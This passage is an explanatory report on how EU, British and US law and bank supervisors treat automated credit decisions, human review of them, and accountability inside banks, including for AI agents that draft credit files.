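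According to the CJEU, the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. Customers must be able to tell which of their data were used in the decision and how, according to heise online's *ECJ*, a news report on the judgment of 27 February 2025. The CJEU held that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most customers could not follow either. The company may instead say how far different data would have changed the result.

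Marta's bank might write that her €6,000 card debt raised her PD the most. It might add that with a debt of €3,000, her PD would have been 15% and a loan officer would have reviewed her application. If Marta repaid half of the debt last month, she can respond by sending the bank a statement that shows it.

A company can't refuse to answer just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. An Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and, according to Rijo, gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

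German authorities have fined lenders for breaching this duty when customers asked why they had been refused. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for giving only general information about its scoring to a man who asked why its software had refused him a credit card. He had a high regular income and a good Schufa score. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a finance company about €492,000 for not properly explaining to several customers with good credit why it had automatically refused them credit cards.

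Automating the decision without a reviewer can cost far more. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride company Uber €824.99 million. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

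Some of Uber's deactivations were temporary, which makes them relevant to a bank that freezes an account for suspected fraud until an analyst can review it. The customer may be unable to pay rent in the meantime. Banks have a defence that Uber may lack, because the GDPR's preamble allows automated fraud monitoring where a law expressly authorises it, but the bank would need to identify that law.

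### The new right to a person in consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive strengthens Marta's position. Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023)). The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

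The directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having someone make a real decision, as it can with Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. Almost every consumer loan uses a credit bureau score or an internal model, so almost every declined consumer can ask for a review, however long the first employee spent on the file. The lender must also tell customers about this right when it declines them after an automated assessment.

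Marta's right to a review doesn't entitle her to a loan. The directive allows lending only when the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer can't approve her out of sympathy. Article 18 doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require a different employee to do it. A bank could send her file back to the man who clicked "confirm", who would have some reason to defend his first answer.

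A directive works through national law, so Marta's exact rights depend on the country she lives in. If that country is late in passing its law, she generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private bank, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The directive protects only consumers, so an electrician who borrows to buy a van for her business has to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR protects sole traders because they are people, but neither law protects a limited company.

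### The AI Act's duties, now due in December 2027

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. A system that only follows rules written entirely by people isn't AI under the act, so the act doesn't cover a bank's policy rules. It is less clear whether the act covers a simple points-based scorecard.

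Two articles of the act deal with the person who oversees a high-risk system. Under Article 14, whoever builds the system, which may be the bank, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the act names. Under Article 26, a bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

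Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right still applies when an employee makes or signs off the decision based on the system's output. It matters mainly where other EU law doesn't already provide such an explanation.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the classification of such systems as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

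A second date, 2 December 2027, may matter more to banks. The act will apply to a high-risk system in service before then only if its design changes significantly after that day. A bank that installs a credit model earlier in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for years without these duties. The exemption gives lenders a reason to keep old models, which tend to become less accurate. It also leaves room for argument about whether a yearly refit on new data is a significant change of design.

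Some of the amendment's changes apply immediately. The original law required banks to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but they must now only take measures to support that understanding. Users of high-risk systems may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank can therefore use such data to check whether a model it bought treats some groups worse than others.

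Articles 14 and 26 describe a capable reviewer but don't require the bank to measure how many errors that reviewer catches, for example by planting test cases. Awareness of a problem is a weak substitute for measurement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one despite a warning.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

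Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

A British bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the customer consented, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell the customer about a significant automated decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In lending, the difference from Article 22 is limited, because many EU lenders can rely on the contract exception and must then provide much the same safeguards.

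The new law defines the boundary more clearly. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its draft of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, lists five things the person should do or have. The table applies them to the employee who handled Marta's file, with some invented details about his work.

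| What the regulator looks for | Marta's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | In time, since the refusal had not gone out, but he hardly reviewed anything |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to change it | Yes, though an approval needs a written justification and a refusal doesn't |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | An hour's course, which didn't cover the model's inputs |
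| Takes the relevant data into account | He looked at the PD and her income, but not at her debts |

He would probably fail to meet the regulator's criteria. He can change the result, but the regulator expects people to meet the criteria every time they make a decision, and he did not look at the fact that raised Marta's PD most. Under the draft, thoroughly checking a sample of files would not be enough either, because the unchecked decisions would still have no meaningful human involvement. The bank should also keep a record of what the person did, and a log showing that he spent 30 seconds and clicked once would help Marta more than the bank.

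Designing the model doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in a decision, because the designers finish long before anyone applies. Typing in the data doesn't count on its own either. In one of the regulator's examples, a bank raises credit limits automatically and looks at a case only when the customer challenges the decision. The regulator treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. It also says that automatically freezing a bank account for suspected fraud can be a significant decision.

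The draft treats policy rules differently. A system that merely applies a simple rule set in advance by a person may not be making a decision of its own. The draft's example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A bank might argue the same about a rule that declines everyone with less than two years of self-employment. If that argument worked, someone turned away by a crude rule would have fewer rights than someone turned away by a careful model, which would be strange. The comparison with payment cards is also weak, because the lending rule depends on a fact about the applicant and may lead the bank to refuse her the loan.

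The draft doesn't have the force of law, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO (2026) reported in May that it had evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement, which suggests that organisations, probably including banks, need the guidance.

### Reasons for every refusal in the United States

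Who makes the decision matters less in American law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether a model, a rule or a committee turned her down.

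A lender must give an applicant its actual reasons for refusing her credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, an article for lenders, quotes the rule that it is not enough to say she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or didn't meet internal standards. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that three months was too short. The explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case has to go further and tell the customer how the company used her data.

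The official commentary on Regulation B from the CFPB, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covers decisions in which models, rules and people each play a part:

| What led to the refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score | The factors that the model scored |
| An automatic rule, such as one against lending to bankrupt applicants | That specific fact |
| An officer's judgement, after the applicant passed the score | The facts the officer reviewed |
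| An officer's judgement, after the score fell in a middle band | Both the model and the officer's review |

An employee's involvement can therefore change which reasons the lender gives, but not whether it must give them. If Marta's reviewer only confirmed the model's refusal, the bank has to report what counted against her in the model. It can't give a plausible reason such as "unstable employment" if neither the model nor the reviewer considered her employment history.

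In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use complex models not to pick reasons from its sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe the decision. Earnest's menu of reasons allegedly had a similar fault.

The changes to Regulation B on 21 July 2026 left the duty to give reasons unchanged. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* amends the rules on discouraging applicants, special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rule expressly removes the test based on a practice's effects.

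This lowers the legal risk of using models relative to that of relying on people. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits treating applicants differently because of their race, so an officer who does this through overrides exposes the bank to the same legal risk as before. A model that doesn't use race but declines one group far more often is now harder to challenge under Regulation B, but other laws still apply. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and states such as Massachusetts enforce their own rules.

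Federal law gives Marta no general right to have a person reconsider her application. California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, Rijo reports, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. Marta can dispute errors in her credit report with the credit bureau and then apply again.

### The 30-second review under each law

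| Law | Do the 30 seconds make it a human decision? | What Marta can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not | An explanation of the logic and a review by a person |
| Consumer Credit Directive | It makes no difference | An explanation, a hearing for her side and a review |
| AI Act | It makes little difference | Nothing under Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027, and perhaps nothing after that if the model is old |
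| British law | Probably not | Information, a hearing for her side, a review by a person and a way to contest the result |
| US federal law | It makes no difference | The principal reasons, but no review |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time. If Marta were 17 and the employee checked her date of birth against her passport, half a minute would be enough. If he had no power to approve her, spending ten minutes on her file would not make the decision his. He changed the result in only two of 500 files, but that doesn't prove he simply accepts whatever the model produces, since the model may rarely be wrong. The fact that he never opened the page with Marta's debts is stronger evidence.

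Whether the employee's review was meaningful matters most in Britain, which has no equivalent of the right in the new directive. If a British court found that it was, Marta would lose the safeguards for automated decisions, while an EU consumer would still have the directive's right.

A token review is poor value for the bank, because the bank pays an employee to click and still owes Marta nearly everything it would owe her after an openly automatic refusal. Suppose the bank declines 10,000 people a year, and 5% of them ask for a review if told they can.

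| Process | Staff time a year |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every refusal | 83 hours |
| 15 minutes on every refusal | 2,500 hours |
| Automatic refusal, then 45 minutes for each of the 500 people who ask | 375 hours |

The last process gives 500 people a proper review for less than a sixth of the cost of giving everyone a moderately careful one. A bank that wants to limit costs will probably choose it wherever the law allows. But it helps only those who ask. If 300 of the refusals are mistakes, and the people wrongly refused are no more likely than others to complain, the reviewers will see just 15 of them. A specific explanation should raise that number, because an applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt she has already repaid has a reason to ask.

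## Who in the bank answers for the decision?

The employee who confirmed Marta's refusal didn't build the model, choose the 16.7% cut-off or decide how many files he would see in a day. Marta can complain to the bank, but someone inside it has to find out what went wrong and fix it, and may lose a bonus or a job over it.

### One bad loan

Large banks usually organise control in three lines. The first is the business that makes the loans, the second is the risk and compliance staff who check it, and the third is internal audit. The three lines and the board above them typically share responsibility for a loan decision.

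| Role | What they control | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The amount of risk the bank takes and the choice of executives | Acting on warnings about lending as a whole |
| Executive in charge of lending | The cut-off, sales targets and staffing | Whether the whole process works |
| Model owner | The model's purpose, data and monitoring | Whether the model suits these loans and still works |
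| Author of the rules | The conditions in each policy rule | Whether each rule still has a good reason |
| Validator | Independent tests of the model | Thorough tests and clear warnings |
| Case reviewer | One application at a time | Checking what the job requires and recording the reasons |
| Internal audit | No part of the decision | Finding out whether the other checks really happen |

Suppose a bank lends £30,000 to a courier who wants two vans, and he stops paying after eight months. The model had put his probability of default (PD) at 6%. About six in a hundred such borrowers default even when everyone does their job, so the bank first has to establish whether there was a fault. The table gives five possible findings.

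| Fault | What the bank finds | Who answers first | Who should have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | His income was £2,500 a month, but an employee entered £5,200 | The employee who verified the income | The owner of the data, if the software never compares entries with bank statements |
| Model | Of 400 couriers with an average PD of 6%, 60 defaulted instead of the expected 24 | The model owner | The validator |
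| Rule | A rule excuses customers of five years' standing from proving their income, even if they have just changed jobs | The author of the rule | The executive, if nobody reviews old rules |
| Cut-off | His correct PD was 12%, and the bank had raised its cut-off to 13% to meet a growth target | The executive | The board |
| Override | His PD was 20%, and an officer approved him because of a delivery contract she never saw | The officer | The manager who countersigned |

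The model's fault shows up only when someone compares loans to many couriers. If the validator warned in writing about self-employed borrowers and the executive used the model anyway, most of the responsibility moves to the executive. If the validator never tested the model on self-employed borrowers, she shares the responsibility with the model owner.

In the cut-off case, everyone below the executive may have made no mistakes. With the figures used for the referral band (a gain of £600 on a good loan and a loss of £5,400 on a bad one), a bank loses an average of £120 on each loan with a PD of 12%. Reviewers could not have prevented these losses, because the software approved the loans automatically.

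More than one fault can contribute to a bad decision. Suppose the employee entered the wrong income and the rule excused the courier from proving it. If the bank reruns the application with the correct income, the result might be a PD of 18% and a refusal. If it keeps the wrong income but removes the exemption, someone asks for proof and finds the mistake. Correcting either fault would have stopped the loan, so splitting the blame into percentages is arbitrary, and the bank should fix both.

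The bank can do this only if it has kept the data as entered, the version of the model used, the rules and cut-off in force that day, and what the reviewer saw on the screen. Without those records, the reviewer may be the only person named in the file.

### The American guidance of April 2026

For 15 years the main US text on these roles was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing the risk of models. SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. In the new guidance, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC tell banks to put more effort into managing models that could do more harm. The potential harm depends on the model itself, including its complexity, assumptions and data, and on how much business relies on it and for what purpose. A simple scorecard that decides half of a bank's loans therefore deserves more attention than an elaborate model that forecasts visits to branches.

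The guidance keeps the central idea of SR 11-7, effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the skill to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the courier model on time lacks independence. One who reports only to the executive with the growth target may be skilled and independent but have no influence.

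The agencies also expect banks to define roles clearly and identify who is responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring. Internal audit examines whether the validator's tests are rigorous but doesn't repeat them. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

If monitoring shows that the courier model is failing, the bank could use an overlay that multiplies every PD by 2.5, the ratio of actual to expected defaults, while the modellers adjust or redevelop the model. Someone has to own the overlay too, or it may stay in place after the modellers have fixed the model.

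A bank that buys a model still has to understand and monitor it, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. The bank can at least compare the model's predictions with what its own borrowers did.

The guidance's definition of a model leaves out deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If a scorecard calculates the courier's PD, a policy rule excuses him from proving his income and an AI agent writes up his file, the guidance covers only the scorecard. The agencies leave controls for the rest to each bank's own risk management. This is a weak arrangement for policy rules, because a strict, outdated rule produces no losses to alert anyone.

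The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on model risk, including generative AI and agents.

SR 11-7 gave the board and senior management their own tasks, but the section on roles in the new guidance mentions neither. To address this gap for agents, an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposes testing whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes, without falling back on a committee or department. This is a good test of whether the bank knows what it is running. But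 a bank could pass by naming a junior employee with no power to switch the agent off, so it should also have to show what that person can do.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's framework of 4 November, which calls AI in general "super intelligence", fills part of the gap because it applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Its stated purpose is to help examiners evaluate how banks use the technology in ordinary business. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components into six pillars. The last column applies them to a hypothetical agent that prepares credit files.

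| Pillar | What it covers | For the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may read accounts and draft the file, but not contact the borrower |
| Risk | The consequences of a bad result | A false sales figure could lead to a loan the borrower can't repay |
| Control | Ways to prevent unsafe or unauthorised actions | An officer approves every file before the bank uses it |
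| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive sees the error rate each month |
| Resilience | Detecting failures and recovering from them | Staff can still prepare files by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testers plant errors, and internal audit checks the results |

Banks may sort their systems into tiers of risk by the potential consequences of a failure, how much power to act the system has, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A bank might apply the idea like this:

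| Use | Consequence of a mistake | Power to act | Oversight | Possible tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a meeting with a borrower | Small | Drafts only | The officer corrects each summary | Low |
| Drafting a credit file with a recommendation | Large | Drafts only | An officer approves each loan | Middle |
| Raising credit card limits | Small for each customer, large in total | Acts alone | Staff watch the totals and can stop it | High |

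Letting human oversight lower an agent's tier is risky. A bank could move an agent from high to middle, and so reduce its testing, by adding an employee who clicks "confirm" after 30 seconds. Oversight should lower the tier only as far as the bank can show that it works, for example by measuring how many planted errors the reviewer finds.

Banks don't have to assess themselves against the OCC's framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but it will probably affect them anyway. Schroeder reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

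*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, attacked the framework on 23 November. The group says the framework does not address the danger that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, so banks have to decide for themselves what AI means for fair lending. It also says the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits that banks set.

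The complaint about boards is partly right. Under the framework's governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, the board and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk and identify accountable executives. The framework mentions them, but makes optional what Better Markets considers a basic duty. The same component may explain the complaint about inconsistency, because elsewhere the OCC tells examiners that AI is not a separate risk and that banks need no separate appetite for it. The two passages don't strictly conflict, since a bank may set one voluntarily, but an examiner could easily think they do.

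On fair lending, the OCC can reply that it wrote a guide for examiners and did not change the law. The framework's compliance component states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations and that AI's opacity can make outcomes harder to explain. American lenders must already give reasons when they refuse credit. But a guide influences what examiners check in the limited time they have.

Better Markets' criticism applies at least as well to the April guidance, which covers the ordinary models behind most refusals. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses good applicants from one group may cost the bank little, so it would hardly count as a risk unless it led to a fine or a lawsuit. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 appendix on compliance in credit scoring the same day, although its booklet on fair lending remains.

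### Personal responsibility in Britain

British regulators can hold an individual executive to account under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to punish executives who said that committees had made the decisions. Each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.

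A regulator that wants to penalise a senior manager for the bank's misconduct must show that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. The courier's default would not be enough. If the higher cut-off led the bank to make thousands of unaffordable loans, the regulator could ask whether the executive had read the reports on losses and what she did about the validator's warning. If she had taken reasonable steps, she would be protected even if the loans were not repaid.

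Most other bank employees must follow conduct rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence. A case reviewer who never opens the files could therefore be personally at fault too, but an executive can't pass her own responsibility down to him under the regime.

An executive could be held responsible for a model from an outside supplier, as the case of Carlos Abarca suggests. He was chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts a vendor's word that its credit agent is accurate would be in a similar position.

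In the United States, supervisors can also fine and ban individual bankers. In 2020 the OCC announced a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban for John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, over the bank's fake accounts. The British regime differs mainly in settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong, which makes it harder for executives to blame each other afterwards.

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But responsibility for particular uses was often divided, with most firms naming three or more people or bodies. If the head of lending, the head of data and a committee all answer for one credit model, each may assume that another has read the validator's report.

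What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when a system acts for itself. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that the regime gives no full answer, because banks sometimes replace human decisions altogether with AI, which may then behave unreasonably. This objection is weaker for lending, because senior managers have never made most loan decisions themselves and already answer for how they choose, limit and monitor the people or systems that do. But a manager can't know in advance how much testing of an AI agent a regulator will later consider enough. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about AI, and it asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

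### When an agent prepares the file

An AI agent can gather a borrower's accounts, calculate ratios, write the analysis and recommend a decision. The consultancy McKinsey described such a trial at an unnamed retail bank in 2025. Staff had spent weeks on each credit memo, taking information from at least ten sources. The agents extracted the data, drafted sections, suggested follow-up questions and gave confidence scores so that staff could concentrate on the doubtful parts. McKinsey, which sells such projects, estimated that productivity could rise by 20% to 60% and that credit decisions could be 30% faster. These estimates of potential gains don't show whether the memos became more or less accurate.

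An officer who prepares a file by hand sees information that she doesn't put in it. While looking for the sales figure, she may notice a late tax payment on the next page. If an agent writes the file, she starts with a finished argument for a decision and sees only what the agent selected. The confidence scores also come from the system she is supposed to check, so when the agent is confident but wrong, the high score directs her away from the error.

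The officer may also have too little time to check the figures. Suppose she used to complete two files a day, and her manager raises this to ten once an agent prepares them. If each file has 60 figures and it takes a minute to compare one with its source, checking them all would take her ten hours a day.

```
Figures to check:     10 files × 60      =  600
Time available:       6 hours            =  360 minutes
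Wrong figures a day:  600 × 1 in 200     =  3
Found at most:        3 × 360 / 600      =  1.8 on average
```

If she spends all day checking figures, she will still miss about two-fifths of the errors, and she will have no time to consider whether the loan is a good idea. Ordinary software could compare most of the figures with their sources, leaving her to make the judgements. If the bank expects her to both check the figures and judge the loan, the manager who set the quota is at least as responsible for the missed errors as she is.

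Agents also make it harder to trace a fault. A bank can rerun the courier's application through a scorecard and get the same PD, but an agent based on a language model may write a different recommendation the second time. The supplier may also have updated the model since. The bank therefore has to save the documents the agent read, the instructions it had and exactly what it wrote.

An agent that acts by itself can make many mistakes before anyone intervenes, so the person who limits how much it can do between checks has more control over the outcome than the person who monitors it. Suppose an agent uses the wrong income field and raises credit card limits by £500 for 200 customers an hour. If an employee notices after six hours, 1,200 customers have £600,000 of extra credit between them. If the agent has to stop after every 100 changes until someone has checked a sample, the total is at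 most £50,000, provided the check finds the fault.

The Bank of England's 2026 survey showed that few firms so far use agents for such sensitive steps. The best-documented uses, such as FNBO's in Omaha, are in alert investigation, where staff still make the decisions. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation that opened on 10 June, also describes banks as more cautious about core financial decisions than about internal work.

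### Doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that accountability for the whole process matters more than checks on individual outputs, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports similar views from three meetings in late 2025 with British banks, global banks and insurers. Participants said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several also thought that firms could not keep validating models in the usual way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The firms would save money if regulators expected fewer manual checks, but the arithmetic of the ten credit files suggests that they have a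 point.

The Financial Stability Board's consultation report lists human oversight as one of 12 sound practices and suggests fitting it to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. Two other practices give a firm's board and senior management a central role and call for clear responsibilities throughout the firm. The practices are options to choose from, not an international standard. According to *Response to Consultation*, a reply from the vendor Certavixx Technologies, the report also discusses the limits of human oversight at scale, and the vendor welcomed that discussion.

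In the EU, meanwhile, the European Banking Authority has met national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI has taken over, including repetitive back-office work, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The British and EU positions are compatible, because a bank can have an executive who answers for the process and still need reviewers for loans where a mistake would be serious. But the British doubts do rule out counting the reviewer's signature as the main control.

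### The moral crumple zone

Such a reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. The operators got much of the blame, though the designers had decided what the light would show. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice.

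A loan reviewer can be in the same position. Say Marta's reviewer approves a fraudulent application that an agent recommended, and the bank loses £50,000. His name is on the approval and he had the authority to refuse. If investigators stop there, they will find human error, and the bank may send him on a course while leaving the agent and the quota unchanged. The next reviewer will make the same mistake. The objection is about safety as well as fairness, because blaming the reviewer hides the cause.

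Supporters of named accountability reply that making someone responsible improves controls when that person can change them. An executive who may be fined for weak oversight has a reason to ask how many files each reviewer gets, pay for tests and read the validator's warnings. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the senior managers' regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were describing their own conduct to their supervisor. Nobody seems to have compared loan errors at banks with and without such a regime.

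Holding executives accountable can also shift blame onto employees who have little control over decisions. An executive worried about proving that she took reasonable steps may require an employee to sign off on every decision, even if he has no time to read the files. She can then use the signatures as evidence of oversight, while he takes the blame for any mistakes. Regulators can discourage this by asking banks for the error rate of the reviews instead of the number of signatures.

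Elish's objection is strongest for a reviewer who has no time, information or power, while the case for holding a named person accountable is strongest for an executive who decides how much of each the reviewer gets. It is reasonable to hold the officer responsible for approving the courier based on a contract she never asked to see, but not for the 240 figures a day that she had no time to check.

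A bank could have reviewers mark which parts of a file they have checked as they work, and let them send back files they had no time to read without counting this against their targets. If a reviewer sent back 30 of 50 files unread in a week, the executive in charge of lending would have to hire another reviewer, accept fewer applications or sign a statement that the bank will make those loans without review.
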